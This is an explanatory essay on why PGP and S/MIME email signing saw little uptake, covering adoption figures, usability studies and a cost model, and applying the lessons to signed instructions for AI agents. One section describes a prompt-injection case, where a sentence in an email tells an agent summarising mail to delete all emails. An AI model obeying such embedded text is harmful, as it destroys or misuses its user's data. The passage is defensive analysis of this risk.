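# Why PGP and S/MIME email signing stayed marginal, and what that implies for trusted-author lists for AI agents

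## Email signing, trusted-author lists and signed instructions

Signing an email adds a short piece of data, a digital signature, that lets the recipient's software check that nobody has changed the message and that the holder of a particular key signed it. Two systems for doing this date from the 1990s. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) lets users make their own keys and vouch for one another's. S/MIME, which many mail programs include, relies on certificates from certification authorities, organisations that vouch for keys. In *Securing Email*, Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) describe S/MIME as a tool that companies and governments adopt to protect trade secrets or satisfy regulators, and PGP as a system that never overcame its lack of users.

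Email signing matters again because of AI agents, programs in which a language model reads text and then acts on it by sending mail, editing files or making payments. One proposal for making agents safer is to have them obey an instruction only if a valid signature shows that an accepted author wrote it. Somebody then has to keep the list of accepted authors, and ordinary people have had the chance to keep such a list for email longer than for anything else.

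Email needed an addition like this because, as Clark and colleagues point out, nothing in the original specifications stops a stranger from putting another person's address in the From line. Mail providers have since fixed part of this with domain signing, in which the sender's mail server signs outgoing mail on behalf of the whole domain. If a message from bob@gmail.com passes the check, a server with Gmail's authority sent it, but the check doesn't show which person owns the account. PGP and S/MIME are meant to show that.

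### One email from Alice to Bob

Suppose Alice runs the finances of a small firm and Bob pays its bills. She sends him a signed email asking him to pay an invoice by Friday, with the account number in the text.

To do so she needs a key pair, which is two related long numbers that her software generates once. She keeps the private key to herself, normally behind a passphrase. She can give the public key to anyone, because knowing it does not help anyone work out the private one. Zimmermann (1994) explained this property to the first generation of PGP users in *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*. Because of it, Alice and Bob never have to share a secret.

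*OpenPGP* (Wouters, Huigens and colleagues), the current standard for PGP messages, sets out the steps for signing. Alice's program computes a digest of the message, a short number that depends on every character. With a sound digest function, nobody can in practice construct a different message with the same digest. The program then computes a signature from the digest and Alice's private key and sends it with the message. Bob's program computes the digest of the text it received and uses Alice's public key to test whether the signature fits. If someone changed the account number on the way, the new digest differs from the one Alice signed and the test fails.

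When the test succeeds, Bob knows that someone with the matching private key signed exactly these bytes. Zimmermann went further, writing that a signature proves the sender to be the true originator, who cannot later disown it, "because the sender alone possesses the secret key". That is right only if nobody has stolen or borrowed Alice's private key and the public key on Bob's machine is really hers. The signed bytes also contain only the context Alice wrote into them, so if she did not name Bob in the text, he can forward the signed request to a colleague and it will pass the check there too.

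Zimmermann gave the standard illustration of a wrong key. Bob downloads what he thinks is Alice's public key from an online bulletin board, but Charlie has broken into the board and replaced her key with his own, labelled with her name. Bob's program then checks signatures correctly but against the wrong key, so it shows messages signed by Charlie as signed by Alice. Zimmermann called the protection of public keys against this kind of tampering "the Achilles' heel of public key cryptography", and most of the complexity in both PGP and S/MIME comes from attempts to deal with it.

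The usual answer is a certificate. *Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (S/MIME) Version 4.0 Message Specification* (Schaad, Ramsdell and Turner, 2019) defines it as something that "binds an entity's name to a public key with a digital signature". A third person, David, signs a statement that this key belongs to Alice. Charlie cannot forge David's signature, so he can no longer pass off his own key as hers. But Bob can only check David's signature if he already has a good copy of David's public key. This is a gain if David vouches for hundreds of people, because Bob needs only David's key to check all of theirs. However, the chain of certificates still has to end in a key that Bob, or whoever supplied his software, accepted without a certificate.

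Even if all of this has gone well and the key is Alice's, she may be dishonest. "Trusting a key is not the same as trusting the key's owner", Zimmermann wrote, adding that one could sign a sociopath's key without risking one's credibility, so long as the key really was his. If Alice were an honest supplier and not the head of finance, the same request, validly signed, would give Bob no reason to pay. Whether she may order a payment depends on how the firm divides its work. No key or certificate of the kind described so far contains that information, and Bob supplies it himself without noticing.

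Cryptography helps a great deal to establish who wrote a signed request, but whether that person has the authority to ask for it is a separate question.

### Two designs

The first serious attempt to secure email was Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM), designed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Every PEM certificate led back to a single central authority. Clark and colleagues cite PEM's slow adaptation to attachments and non-English characters as one reason it ended. Industry then turned to S/MIME, while privacy advocates, who disliked the central hierarchy, turned to PGP.

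PGP came out first, on 6 June 1991, and the version with what Zimmermann calls the distributed trust model followed in September 1992 (Zimmermann 2021, *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*). In that model, later known as the web of trust, there is no appointed authority. Users make their own keys, sign the keys of people they know, and accept a stranger's key when enough people they trust have signed it. The 1994 guide presented this as a political choice as much as a technical one, contrasting official schemes that "dictate who you must trust" with PGP, where users decide for themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which issues most internet standards, later took over the format under the name OpenPGP and published the current version on 31 July 2024.

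The company RSA Data Security developed S/MIME in the early 1990s, and IETF standards followed in 1999. In S/MIME, an authority vouches for Alice by issuing her a certificate that contains her name, a serial number, a period of validity and usually her email address. *Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (S/MIME) Version 4.0 Certificate Handling* (Schaad, Ramsdell and Turner, 2019) requires Bob's software to compare the address in the From line with any address in the certificate. The software must also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, meaning it has announced that nobody should accept it any more.

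S/MIME dropped PEM's single root authority. Any organisation can act as the authority for its own certificates, and Clark and colleagues call this the most common use. A company with an IT department can issue a certificate to every employee and set every mail program to accept the company's authority, so employees don't need to know anything about it. Someone without such a department has to obtain a certificate alone and find other people's. Broadly, PGP leaves the work of judging keys to the user, while S/MIME gives it to an institution, so people who belong to no institution have reason to find both inconvenient. Clark and colleagues argue that having two incompatible systems also left buyers undecided and held back secure email in general.

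### Why an AI agent is exposed

Bob asks an AI agent to summarise his morning's mail. One message, from Charlie, includes a sentence telling the reader to delete all emails. The agent's language model receives Bob's request and Charlie's message as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which sentences are Bob's instructions and which are only material to summarise. If the model treats Charlie's sentence as an instruction, the agent deletes the mail. This is called prompt injection, and the example comes from *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024). Suo judged that a model without defences would very probably pass on the command to delete, and found the remedies then in use, such as filtering suspicious text or putting markers around the untrusted part, inadequate. The attacker only has to get text in front of the agent, in a message, a shared document or a web page, and needs no access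 to Bob's computer.

It is easy to see why signing looks like a remedy. Charlie can write any sentence he likes, in any language or disguise, but he cannot produce Alice's signature without her private key. An ordinary program can do the check before the text counts as an instruction at all, so it does not matter how persuasive Charlie's wording is. Everything without a valid signature the agent may read as information but must not obey. (Suo's own design is a cruder relative of this, with a secret code word in place of the key pair.)

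The remedy has the same gaps as Alice's email. It doesn't help if Alice signs something foolish. If she pastes a supplier's letter into her message and signs the whole message, her signature also covers the supplier's text, including anything Charlie slipped into it. The agent also has to know which key is Alice's for the remedy to work at all.

### The list that Bob and the agent both need

A trusted-author list records which authors' keys or identities a person or program accepts, and for what. Bob's mail program already depends on one. In PGP it is the public key ring, a file of other people's keys on Bob's computer. Each signature carries a short identifier of the key that made it, and the program looks up that key on the ring. If the key is missing, the program cannot check the signature. If Charlie has put his own key there under Alice's name, the program will accept his signatures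 as hers, which is why Zimmermann told users to keep a backup of the ring on write-protected media. In S/MIME the list consists mainly of the authorities the mail program accepts, plus any certificates Bob has stored. Bob may never have seen it, since his software supplier or employer usually fills it in.

The current standards give little guidance on maintaining such a list. Wouters and colleagues place the storage and management of keys outside the scope of OpenPGP. Schaad and colleagues warn that software should not accept an authority simply because it vouches for itself, and should use "some other mechanism" to decide which authorities to trust. This division of labour is reasonable, because a message format has to be the same for everyone while each person chooses their own contacts, but it leaves somebody to maintain the list by hand.

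PGP's key ring also covers less than the word "trust" suggests. Zimmermann told users to separate the question of whether a key belongs to the person it appears to belong to from the question of whether that person can be relied on to vouch for other keys. PGP can often work out the first, but only the user can decide the second. Bob can't learn from either answer whether Alice is allowed to order a payment. This is harmless when a human reads the email, because Bob knows what Alice's job is.

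An agent doesn't start out knowing what each sender is entitled to ask for. If its list contains only keys, every accepted author can have it do anything it is able to do, so a colleague whom Bob added to move meetings could also have it empty the company's account. A usable entry would need to include the key, the fact that it is Alice's, and the limits of what she may ask for, such as payments to existing suppliers but no deletion of mail. Someone has to write those limits and update them when Alice changes jobs.

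### What has to work

For one signed instruction to do its job, whether the reader is Bob or his agent, seven things have to happen.

1. Alice makes a key pair, keeps the private key from thieves and does not lose it herself.
2. She publishes the public key so that it can reach Bob. She might hand it to him, or upload it to a key server, a public database where anyone can post a key under a name.
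3. Someone ties the key to her. Since anyone can post a key under any name, this takes a phone call to Alice, a signature from David or a certificate from an authority.
4. Bob, or someone acting for him, accepts the key and puts it on the list.
5. Software checks the signature, and Bob or the agent does something sensible if the check fails or if there is no signature at all.
6. Bob or his firm decides what Alice may ask for.
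7. Someone takes her off the list, or changes her entry, when circumstances change.

Any one failure is enough to spoil the result, but the consequences differ. If Alice never makes a key, her instructions go unsigned and the agent ignores them, which is a nuisance. If Bob accepts Charlie's key as hers, the agent follows Charlie's instructions as if they were Alice's, and trusts them more than it would have without signatures.

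*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) judged PGP's usability by a list of the least that ordinary people must manage within a few hours of reasonably motivated effort. The list included making a key pair, publishing the public key, getting other people's keys and verifying signatures, while avoiding dangerous errors such as trusting a wrong key or forgetting the passphrase. It deliberately left out signing other people's keys, judging a key by the signatures on it, and revocation, although the paper called these tasks important. Even this minimum, which was meant to be modest, covers the third step only in part and omits the seventh. It also omits the sixth, since the paper was about mail between people.

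The seventh step covers two different events. One is the theft or loss of a key. An S/MIME authority can put the key's certificate on a signed list of revoked certificates, which mail programs must consult. A PGP user whose key is stolen should, in Zimmermann's words, "get the word out quickly to all interested parties (good luck)". The other event is a change of job, as when Alice moves from finance to sales. Her key has not been lost or stolen, so there is no reason to revoke it, and her signatures will keep passing the check. She will keep her old authority until someone edits Bob's list, or the agent's.

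## How little email is signed, and the reasons people give

Few people take the first of these steps, making a key pair. The best evidence comes from one German university, where *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022) analysed 27 years of email for any use of S/MIME or PGP. The data covered 37,089 users and 81,612,595 messages. Earlier researchers had mostly given volunteers the software and watched them struggle, which can show why people give up but not what share of real mail is signed.

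Across the whole period, people signed 2.8% of the messages (roughly 2.3 million) and encrypted 0.06% (about 49,000). Only 5.46% of the users, about 2,000 people, ever used S/MIME or PGP, and they were six times as likely to use S/MIME as PGP. The 0.06% figure covers only encryption, so it does not represent secure email as a whole. Signing was almost fifty times as common as encryption. One likely reason is that a sender can sign without the recipient's help but needs the recipient's public key to encrypt.

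If the 5.46% sent as much mail per person as everyone else, and if all the signed messages were theirs, they signed about half of what they sent. Neither assumption is safe, because some signed messages may have come from outside the university and some users probably got their keys late in the 27 years. Still, this rough calculation suggests that signing is rare mainly because few people start.

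Stransky's dissertation, *Challenges in using cryptography*, identifies this university as Leibniz University Hannover. The university had its own certification authority to tie keys to people, which made starting easier than it is at most places, but hardly anyone used it. TU Graz, an Austrian technical university, also encourages signing, and its user guide, *Email and Digital Signature*, recommends signing every email if possible and encrypting only where the content requires it.

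One university can't represent email in general. A company that requires every employee to sign would have a far higher share of signed mail, and a small business with no IT department would probably have a lower one. An average over 27 years also hides any rise or fall within the period, and stored messages don't show whether recipients ever looked at the signatures. But Hannover was a fairly favourable case, with educated users and a certificate authority on site, so people without those advantages probably don't sign more of their mail unless they are told to.

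In *S/MINE*, Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues (2025) collected more than 41 million certificates from public address books and found that 38 million of them met the requirements for S/MIME. A certificate's holder may never have signed a message, so this count does not update the 2.8% figure. It does suggest that a shortage of certificates is not the main obstacle, at least inside organisations that issue them in bulk.

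### Counting PGP users

Many PGP users upload their public keys to key servers, where anyone can count them. Braun and Oostveen (2018), in *Encryption for the masses?*, took a May 2016 copy of 4,270,992 keys and kept the 4.11 million that had a plausible creation date and a usable email address. In June 2016 they emailed survey invitations to 200,000 of those addresses, chosen at random. About 29% of the invitations bounced, and 3,727 current and former users filled in the questionnaire.

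They estimated that PGP had around 550,000 active users, or one internet user in 6,000 at the time. If 29% of all the addresses are dead, about 2.9 million keys remain. Respondents said they had four keys on average, which implies some 730,000 people, and about a quarter of respondents had given PGP up.

The weakest part of this estimate is the figure of four keys per person. People who answer a long questionnaire about PGP are likely to be enthusiasts, and enthusiasts make more keys. The key servers held an average of 1.3 keys per email address. If every address belonged to a different person, the same method would give about 1.6 million active users. Former users were probably less inclined to reply, so the true number would be lower. Either way, the total is tiny for software that had been available for 25 years.

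The respondents were an unusual group. Of them, 94.9% were men, 87.2% had a university education or its equivalent, and 58.4% worked in IT. Most had started using PGP out of curiosity (71.2%), while fewer had started in order to reach somebody confidentially (29.1%) or because their work required it (19.2%). Almost all of those who encrypted email with PGP did so with only some of their contacts. About 370 people wrote back to the researchers, some to ask why the invitation was neither signed nor encrypted. Braun and Oostveen had wanted to sign it, but the survey platform couldn't do so.

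Few of these users had vouched for anyone else. Around 600,000 keys had another person's signature on them, and 400,000 had been used to sign other keys. Braun and Oostveen give the share with another person's signature as both 12% and 15%. The correct share of the keys they analysed is 15%, and the 12% seems to come from dividing by the number of signatures.

### What people say they want

There is some evidence that people care about forged mail, so indifference may not explain the low figures. Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Email*, asked 50 people which security goals mattered to them. Of these, 78% wanted to be sure that nobody else could write email in their name, and 80% wanted to be sure that nobody could change their messages on the way. Reuter and colleagues concluded that for many users signing matters more than encrypting.

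The survey is a weak basis for a general claim. It ran for twelve days at the end of 2018, and most respondents were under 30 and were students or IT employees. The 78% is 39 of 50 people. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about twelve points either way, and this sample was not random. About a quarter of the respondents used PGP, several times the share at Hannover who had ever used PGP or S/MIME. *Usability of End-to-End Encryption in E-Mail Communication*, a journal version of the study, also appeared in 2021.

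It is also easy to call something important in a questionnaire without acting on it. But even if the 78% is about right for the wider public, it doesn't contradict the 2.8%, because these respondents wanted nobody else to be able to write as them, and signing their own mail doesn't ensure that. If Alice signs every message she sends, Charlie can still send an unsigned one in her name. Bob is protected only if he has learned to expect her signature, notices that it is missing, and refuses to act on the message. Stopping Charlie therefore depends on what other people's software accepts. Domain signing comes closer to doing this, since a receiving server can use it to reject forged mail before Bob sees it, and Alice doesn't have to do any work.

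An AI agent that ignores every unsigned instruction would also meet the wish, at least for instructions. Email is different because people have to read unsigned mail all day.

### Explanations, and how they fare

In Reuter and colleagues' survey, 60% of respondents had never heard of PGP and 64% had never heard of S/MIME, even though the group was young and included many IT workers. People who don't know a tool exists haven't weighed its benefits and drawbacks, so the explanations below apply to the minority who knew about signing and to the firms that could have introduced it for everyone else.

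**Security is a secondary goal.** People open a mail program to send mail, and they skip security steps that interrupt them. Brooke and Paige (2018), in *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography*, cite two papers that defend this behavior as reasonable. Herley argued in 2009 that users are often rational to reject security advice because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents, and Böhme and Grossklags made a similar point about human attention as a scarce resource. If this is right, protection that doesn't interrupt users should have spread, and it has. Blechschmidt and Stock found that over 96% of the reachable mail servers in the ten million most popular domains accept encrypted connections, which administrators switch on and users never see. The motives of PGP users also fit, since people who try a security tool out of curiosity have briefly made security their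 main goal. The explanation fits the evidence well, but it would apply to almost any optional security measure, so it explains little about signing in particular.

**The sender does the work of signing, but the receiver gets the benefit.** Alice has to get a certificate, renew it and move it to her new laptop, but if Charlie forges a payment request, Bob's firm loses the money. *Why Doesn't Jane Protect Her Privacy?* lists misaligned incentives and incomplete ideas of what could go wrong among the reasons for the low uptake of encryption, and its authors doubt that easier software alone would change much. The incentive argument is plausible for signing too, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A test could compare mail within a single firm, where the same budget covers both the work of signing and the losses from forgery, with mail between strangers. Hannover's preference for S/MIME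 over PGP is consistent with the argument, since with S/MIME the institution takes over part of the sender's work, but it could equally reflect the fact that many mail programs have S/MIME built in.

**Few receivers can check.** This is the critical-mass argument. Suppose signing takes Alice an effort *c* each year, and she gains a benefit *b* each year from each of the *n* correspondents who would check her signatures and act on a missing one. Signing is worthwhile for her only if *n* × *b* is larger than *c*. When almost nobody checks, *n* is close to zero and she doesn't sign. Her correspondents then see few signatures and have no reason to learn to check them, so *n* stays low. If everybody checked, signing would be worth the same effort. Both situations are stable, so moving from one to the other requires somebody to accept a loss for a while or a whole group to switch at once.

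People who tried these systems describe exactly this problem. Among former PGP users in Braun and Oostveen's survey, 72.4% had stopped because they had nobody to write to, about three times as many as blamed the interface (23.8%). Reuter and colleagues report that 70% could not use PGP for all their mail because the recipient didn't use it, and that 61% said the same of S/MIME. (Those two figures look like 14 of the 20 people who had heard of PGP and 11 of the 18 who had heard of S/MIME.)

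A lack of partners doesn't explain the Hannover data as well. Stransky and colleagues looked at pairs of S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, so that each could encrypt to the other, and only 3.36% of the mail between them was encrypted. They also found that using several mail programs reduced both signing and encrypting, which suggests that the trouble of getting one key into every program remains even when people have partners they can encrypt to.

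Critical mass should also matter less for signing than for encrypting, because Bob can still read an S/MIME-signed message if his software can't check the signature. It hardly matters if Bob runs an AI agent, because he can have the agent check every message from the first day, and only the few people who give it instructions have to sign.

**The risk of forgery is usually low.** Most mail is of no interest to a forger. Brooke and Paige rate the risk that someone impersonates Alice in mail to a friend as very low, and 25.3% of Braun and Oostveen's former users said they had no need to encrypt anything. More than 60% of Reuter and colleagues' respondents could imagine someone tampering with their mail, but that doesn't mean it had happened to them. Even contracts mostly do without strong signatures. Brooke and Paige explain that under English law a plain email can conclude a contract, and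 a typed name or an email address can count as an electronic signature. In a dispute, the party relying on the signature has to prove that it is genuine, and courts can look at ordinary business records to decide.

This seems to be the strongest explanation for why private mail goes unsigned. It is much weaker for a firm's finance department, where forgeries do occur and are expensive, so it can't explain why small businesses don't sign their payment requests.

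**Work talk moved to chat.** Messaging apps took over many conversations that people might once have wanted to protect, and they encrypt by default. Braun and Oostveen point out that WhatsApp reached a billion people within a few years. But the timing is wrong for this to be a main cause. People created the most new PGP keys between 1997 and 2001, at 250,000 to 350,000 a year, and the number then fell by more than half, long before WhatsApp existed. It rose again from 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance, when chat apps were already everywhere. Email hasn't faded either. The updated version of *SoK*, a survey by Clark and colleagues, cites an estimate of over 306 billion messages a day in 2020. Sequoia PGP's *Yes, We Want Cryptographic Protection for Email* (2021), a defence of email encryption by developers of OpenPGP software, adds that email is often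 the only channel that all members of even a small group share.

### Whether a signature is worth having

Brooke and Paige argue that most people lose nothing by not signing their email. They see "no real value in signed email" unless the user has good reason to fear that someone will forge or alter messages, and the two parties have also had a chance to confirm, ideally face to face, that the certificates are the right ones.

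Brooke and Paige followed a signed message through its life. Getting a certificate is slow, and importing it took them eight or nine steps, depending on the mail program. When public-sector staff sent them signed mail, the certificates came from the organisation's own authority. Its list of revoked certificates was on a server that outsiders couldn't reach, so they couldn't check whether a certificate was still valid. Some mail programs ignored valid signatures or failed to verify messages they had sent themselves, and some mail servers rewrote messages so that the signatures no longer matched. Users who see such false alarms learn to ignore real ones. Brooke and Paige suspected that if they signed with a revoked key, their correspondents would take a long time to notice.

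The programs they tested were from early 2011, so the details are dated. The reasoning doesn't depend on those details, because a signature that nobody checks has no value however well the software works.

The best reply is that the second condition is stricter than it needs to be. Brooke and Paige themselves report a 2005 experiment by Garfinkel and Miller with trust on first use, in which a program accepts a key when it first appears and warns if it later changes. Garfinkel and Miller concluded that this was more secure than having no cryptographic protection, but wouldn't cure the problems of email. If Bob has received two years of ordinary business mail signed with one key, he has decent evidence that the key is Alice's, even if they have never met. A forger would have had to impersonate her from the first message and throughout those two years.

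The first condition can also mislead. Alice doesn't know in advance which message Charlie will imitate. If she starts signing only once she has reason to worry, Bob won't have a history of signed mail that would make an unsigned message look odd. Perhaps the best argument for advice like TU Graz's is that routinely signing harmless messages makes an unsigned one stand out.

But this reply only works if Bob notices the exception. For human readers in a busy office, Brooke and Paige's pessimism seems closer to the truth. Their conclusion holds for mail between friends, but not for a small class of messages, such as payment requests, where the fear is justified and colleagues can easily confirm a key in person.

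### A year of signing, costed

A worked example shows how much depends on whether anyone notices. Its only sourced input is Gutmann's 2003 estimate, cited by Brooke and Paige, that a skilled technical user needs between 30 minutes and 4 hours to obtain a key from a public authority. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose Alice needs a new certificate every year. She spends two hours getting and installing it, and another hour on related tasks such as copying the key to her phone and explaining the strange attachment to people who ask. If an hour of her time is worth €40, signing costs her 3 × €40 = €120 a year.

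The expected loss avoided is *p* × *L* × *s*, where *p* is the chance that in a given year someone sends a forged message in her name to a person who could act on it, *L* is the loss if the recipient acts on it, and *s* is the chance that the missing signature stops the recipient from acting.

| Case (illustrative) | *p* | *L* | *s* | Expected loss avoided per year | Cost of signing per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
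| Alice writes to friends | 0.5% | €500 | 10% | €0.25 | €120 |
| Alice runs a firm's finances, and Bob reads mail as most people do | 2% | €50,000 | 10% | €100 | €120 |
| The same, but Bob must refuse unsigned payment requests | 2% | €50,000 | 90% | €900 | €120 |

Better software wouldn't make signing worthwhile in the first case. Even at the bottom of Gutmann's range, with half an hour of work and no side effects, signing would cost €20 to avoid an expected loss of 25 cents. The second case is close to break-even, which it reaches when *s* is 12%. The only change from the second case to the third is that the firm has given Bob a rule; the cryptography is the same.

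Bob will also refuse genuine requests that Alice sends from a device without her key. If that happens once a month and takes each of them 15 minutes, it adds €240 a year to the cost of the rule (12 × 30 minutes × €40 an hour). The total of €360 is still well below €900, so the firm should want the rule. Alice may not, since she does most of the work and the money she protects belongs to the firm.

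If an AI agent handles the invoices in Bob's place, *s* should be higher still, because a program checks every time. But it would reject Alice's unsigned requests just as reliably, and someone would have to handle those by hand.

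## Making and keeping a signing key

The cost estimate assumed that Alice could do the work herself, spending two hours to get a certificate and another hour a year on everything else. Since 1999, researchers have tested that assumption by giving ordinary email users PGP or similar software and watching them try to use it. The tasks differ somewhat between PGP and S/MIME.

| Task | PGP | S/MIME |
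|---|---|---|
| Create a key pair | Her program makes one on request | Her software or the authority makes one, and she applies for a certificate |
| Protect the private key | A passphrase | A password on the key or on the computer |
| Back it up | She exports the private key to a file | She exports the certificate together with the private key |
| Install it on each device | She copies the private key across | She imports the exported file and assigns it to her email account |
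| Renew | Only if she gave the key an expiry date | At least every 825 days, if the authority is a public one |
| Revoke after loss or theft | She needs the private key, or a revocation certificate made earlier, and must spread the news herself | She asks the authority to do it |

### Twelve people and PGP 5.0

Whitten and Tygar chose PGP 5.0 because its interface looked good by ordinary standards, so nobody could blame failures on carelessly made software. Their twelve participants were experienced email users aged 20 to 49 with at least some college education. None could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography.

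Each participant played a political campaign coordinator who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted email. The researchers ran the team's email accounts and replied in character, giving no more help than a colleague plausibly would. Participants had 90 minutes and could consult the manuals.

To encrypt a message for Bob, the sender uses Bob's public key, and only Bob's private key can decrypt it. Eleven of the twelve participants worked out how to encrypt a message, but seven of them used only their own public keys, so nobody on the team could read what they sent. Two of the seven corrected the mistake after fairly explicit hints. Another participant made five key pairs, one for each team member, and encrypted with those. The twelfth kept looking for a way to turn encryption on.

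By the end, four of the twelve participants had sent correctly signed and encrypted mail to the team. One team member had an older type of key and could not open a message encrypted for the whole group at once. Two of the four never solved this problem, so only two participants got a readable message to all five team members. Three participants sent the secret unencrypted. Two noticed immediately, but the third seemed to believe that the software had encrypted it for him.

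Eight participants fetched the team's public keys from the key server, five of them after some prompting. Only three of the eight wondered whether the keys were genuine. One accepted them because the campaign manager had signed them all, as PGP's designers hoped people would. Another became very distressed and got no further in her last ten minutes, and the third raised the question only five minutes before the end. None of the three used the labels that show PGP's own estimate of whether a key is valid.

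Twelve people are too few for a reliable percentage, and the hints varied with the questions people asked. But the hints probably helped people do better than they would have at home, where nobody writes back to explain what went wrong.

### What automation repaired

Later programs automated some of this work. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) reported a pilot test of PGP 9 with six novices. A step-by-step assistant guided them through making a key, and they generally had no trouble with it. PGP 9 also encrypted and decrypted in the background. All six could read encrypted mail, but none managed to send any. While they were writing a message, the program did not show whether it would encrypt it, and it reported success only after the message had gone. Some kept clicking the S/MIME buttons in their mail program, which were unrelated to PGP. Only three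 obtained all the public keys they needed, and none managed to verify them.

A more modern interface didn't help much when users still had to handle the keys. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail and had a rating of 4.6 out of 5 from 242 Chrome Web Store users. They recruited ten pairs of friends, all students, and put the two friends in each pair in separate rooms. One had to send the other tax details in an encrypted email and get an encrypted code back.

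One of the ten pairs succeeded, taking the full 45 minutes, and it was the only pair in which somebody had already learned about public key cryptography. In two pairs the first friend never sent a message, and in another two the second friend did not know what to do with the encrypted text. Seven pairs, including the successful one, at some point encrypted with the sender's own key, the same mistake that seven of the twelve participants had made in 1999. One participant said that in real life he would have given up after five minutes and phoned. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to about 45%, but even that would be a poor result for university students.

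The results were very different when software managed the keys. *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, also by Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), tested an improved version of Private WebMail, a Gmail add-on that creates and exchanges keys without involving the user. Fifty-one people, nearly all students, carried out six tasks each, and in those 306 tasks they sent sensitive information unencrypted six times. They gave the add-on an average of 80 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 34.5 for Mailvelope. All but nine wanted to start using Private WebMail.

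Only part of the gap between the two scores is due to key handling. In the Private WebMail test, participants emailed a researcher who knew what to do, while in the Mailvelope test both sides were beginners and had to get each other started. Still, Private WebMail users couldn't encrypt with the wrong key, because they didn't have to choose one.

Automation also caused problems. Users of an earlier version of Private WebMail found the encryption so quick that they doubted it had happened, so the researchers added a 1.5-second delay for each recipient, during which the program shows whom it is encrypting for. Users also had to click a bookmark to start the add-on each time they reopened Gmail, which they could forget to do. Three of the six leaks happened this way. Two people never started the add-on, and one reloaded the page and continued without it. Although a tutorial explained what the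 software protected, 19 of the 51 participants were unsure whether it guaranteed that a message was authentic.

Somebody also has to hold the keys that the user no longer sees. In their Mailvelope paper, Ruoti and colleagues count the earlier Private WebMail study among attempts at key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys. They judge this approach less secure than ordinary PGP. A third party with Alice's decryption key could read her mail, and with her signing key it could write mail in her name that Bob's program would accept.

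### How much of this applies to signing

Nearly all of these tests were mainly about encryption, so one can object that they have little to do with unsigned email. Signing doesn't require the recipient's key, so signers can't make the mistake that seven participants made in 1999 and seven pairs made in 2015.

The 1999 results support this objection better than their reputation suggests. Everyone who managed to encrypt a message also signed it, although one person signed with the keys he had made for his teammates. The other ten signed with their own keys and made their public keys available to the team, by uploading them to the key server or emailing them. So ten of the twelve novices completed the sender's part of signing, compared with four who completed the encryption task.

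Three of the ten published their keys only after a reminder, however, and another three worried that they might be publishing their private keys as well, because PGP 5.0 showed each key pair as a single icon that they couldn't split. The program didn't publish private keys, but the worry was reasonable. The instructions also told everyone to sign, so Whitten and Tygar couldn't tell whether participants saw signing as anything more than following instructions.

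The six novices with PGP 9 did much worse, and none of them could sign a message. To sign, they had to right-click a small icon in the corner of the screen, and nothing in the mail program pointed them to it. Sheng and colleagues concluded that signing had become harder than in PGP 5. Their sample is tiny, but together the two studies suggest that people who know no cryptography can sign if there is a visible button for it. Where the mail program has such a button and the key is already in place, the difficulty of signing is therefore a weak explanation for unsigned mail.

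The mistakes people make with private keys in encryption also occur in signing, and some become more serious. In 2015, three Mailvelope pairs repeated the mistake of the man who made keys for his teammates in 1999, generating a key pair with the friend's details on it. When such a key is used for encryption, the friend can't open the message, so the mistake comes to light quickly. But if Alice makes a signing key with Bob's details, she has a working key under his name that he doesn't control. If she uploads it, it stays, because the key servers of the time accepted new information but never deleted any.

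Another Mailvelope participant, unable to get his friend to read a message, exported his private key and emailed it to the friend along with the password. The researchers asked him to try again without sending the key. Sharing an encryption key this way exposes past and future mail, and sharing a signing key would let the friend, or anyone who later gets into the friend's mailbox, sign messages as the owner. Whitten and Tygar called this the barn door property of security, meaning that once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't already copied it.

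These tests are also weak evidence about keeping a key. No participant had more than 90 minutes with the software. In the Private WebMail study, participants closed and reopened the browser to simulate the passing of several weeks. Real signers have to deal with new laptops, forgotten passphrases and expired certificates, usually long after they have forgotten how they set things up.

### Getting and moving a certificate

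With S/MIME, Alice doesn't have to learn some of PGP's concepts, such as key servers. But an individual without an IT department has to get a certificate into the right place, which is hard even for people who understand certificates.

Around 2012, for example, someone who wanted a free S/MIME certificate filled in a form on a certificate authority's website. Her web browser created and stored the private key, so she had to collect the certificate with the same browser on the same computer. The browser then prompted her to keep a backup copy without showing her where the certificate was. Her mail program stored certificates separately and didn't check the browser's. To transfer hers, she had to work out that "Backup" in Firefox produces the file that "Import" in Thunderbird reads, set a password for that file, and then select the certificate in her email account settings. If she had certificates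 for two addresses from the same authority, the list might not show which was which.

Each program was reasonable on its own. Browsers stored certificates mainly so that people could log in to websites, and the word "backup" made sense for that. The trouble came from using several programs together, and users would have had it even if they understood public keys. Interfaces have changed since then, but an individual signer still has to repeat the import on every device.

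The certification authority can make the key for Alice, which saves her a confusing step. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certification authorities and software suppliers, allows this in its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted S/MIME Certificates* (2026), which cover certificates from authorities that mail programs accept automatically. The authority must send Alice the private key in protected form and may not keep an archive copy without her permission. However, this arrangement weakens the claim that nobody except Alice has ever held the key, and she has to trust that the authority followed the rules.

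### Renewal

The same rules limit a certificate to 825 days, about two years and three months. Until 15 July 2025, authorities could still issue an older type that lasted 1,185 days, about three years and three months. Wilson (2024), in *Phasing out Legacy S/MIME Certificates*, told the certification authorities that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, accepts about the coming cut. GlobalSign, a certification authority, told its customers in *Update planned with respect to latest S/MIME CA/Browser forum guidelines for S/MIME* (2024) that its three-year option would end.

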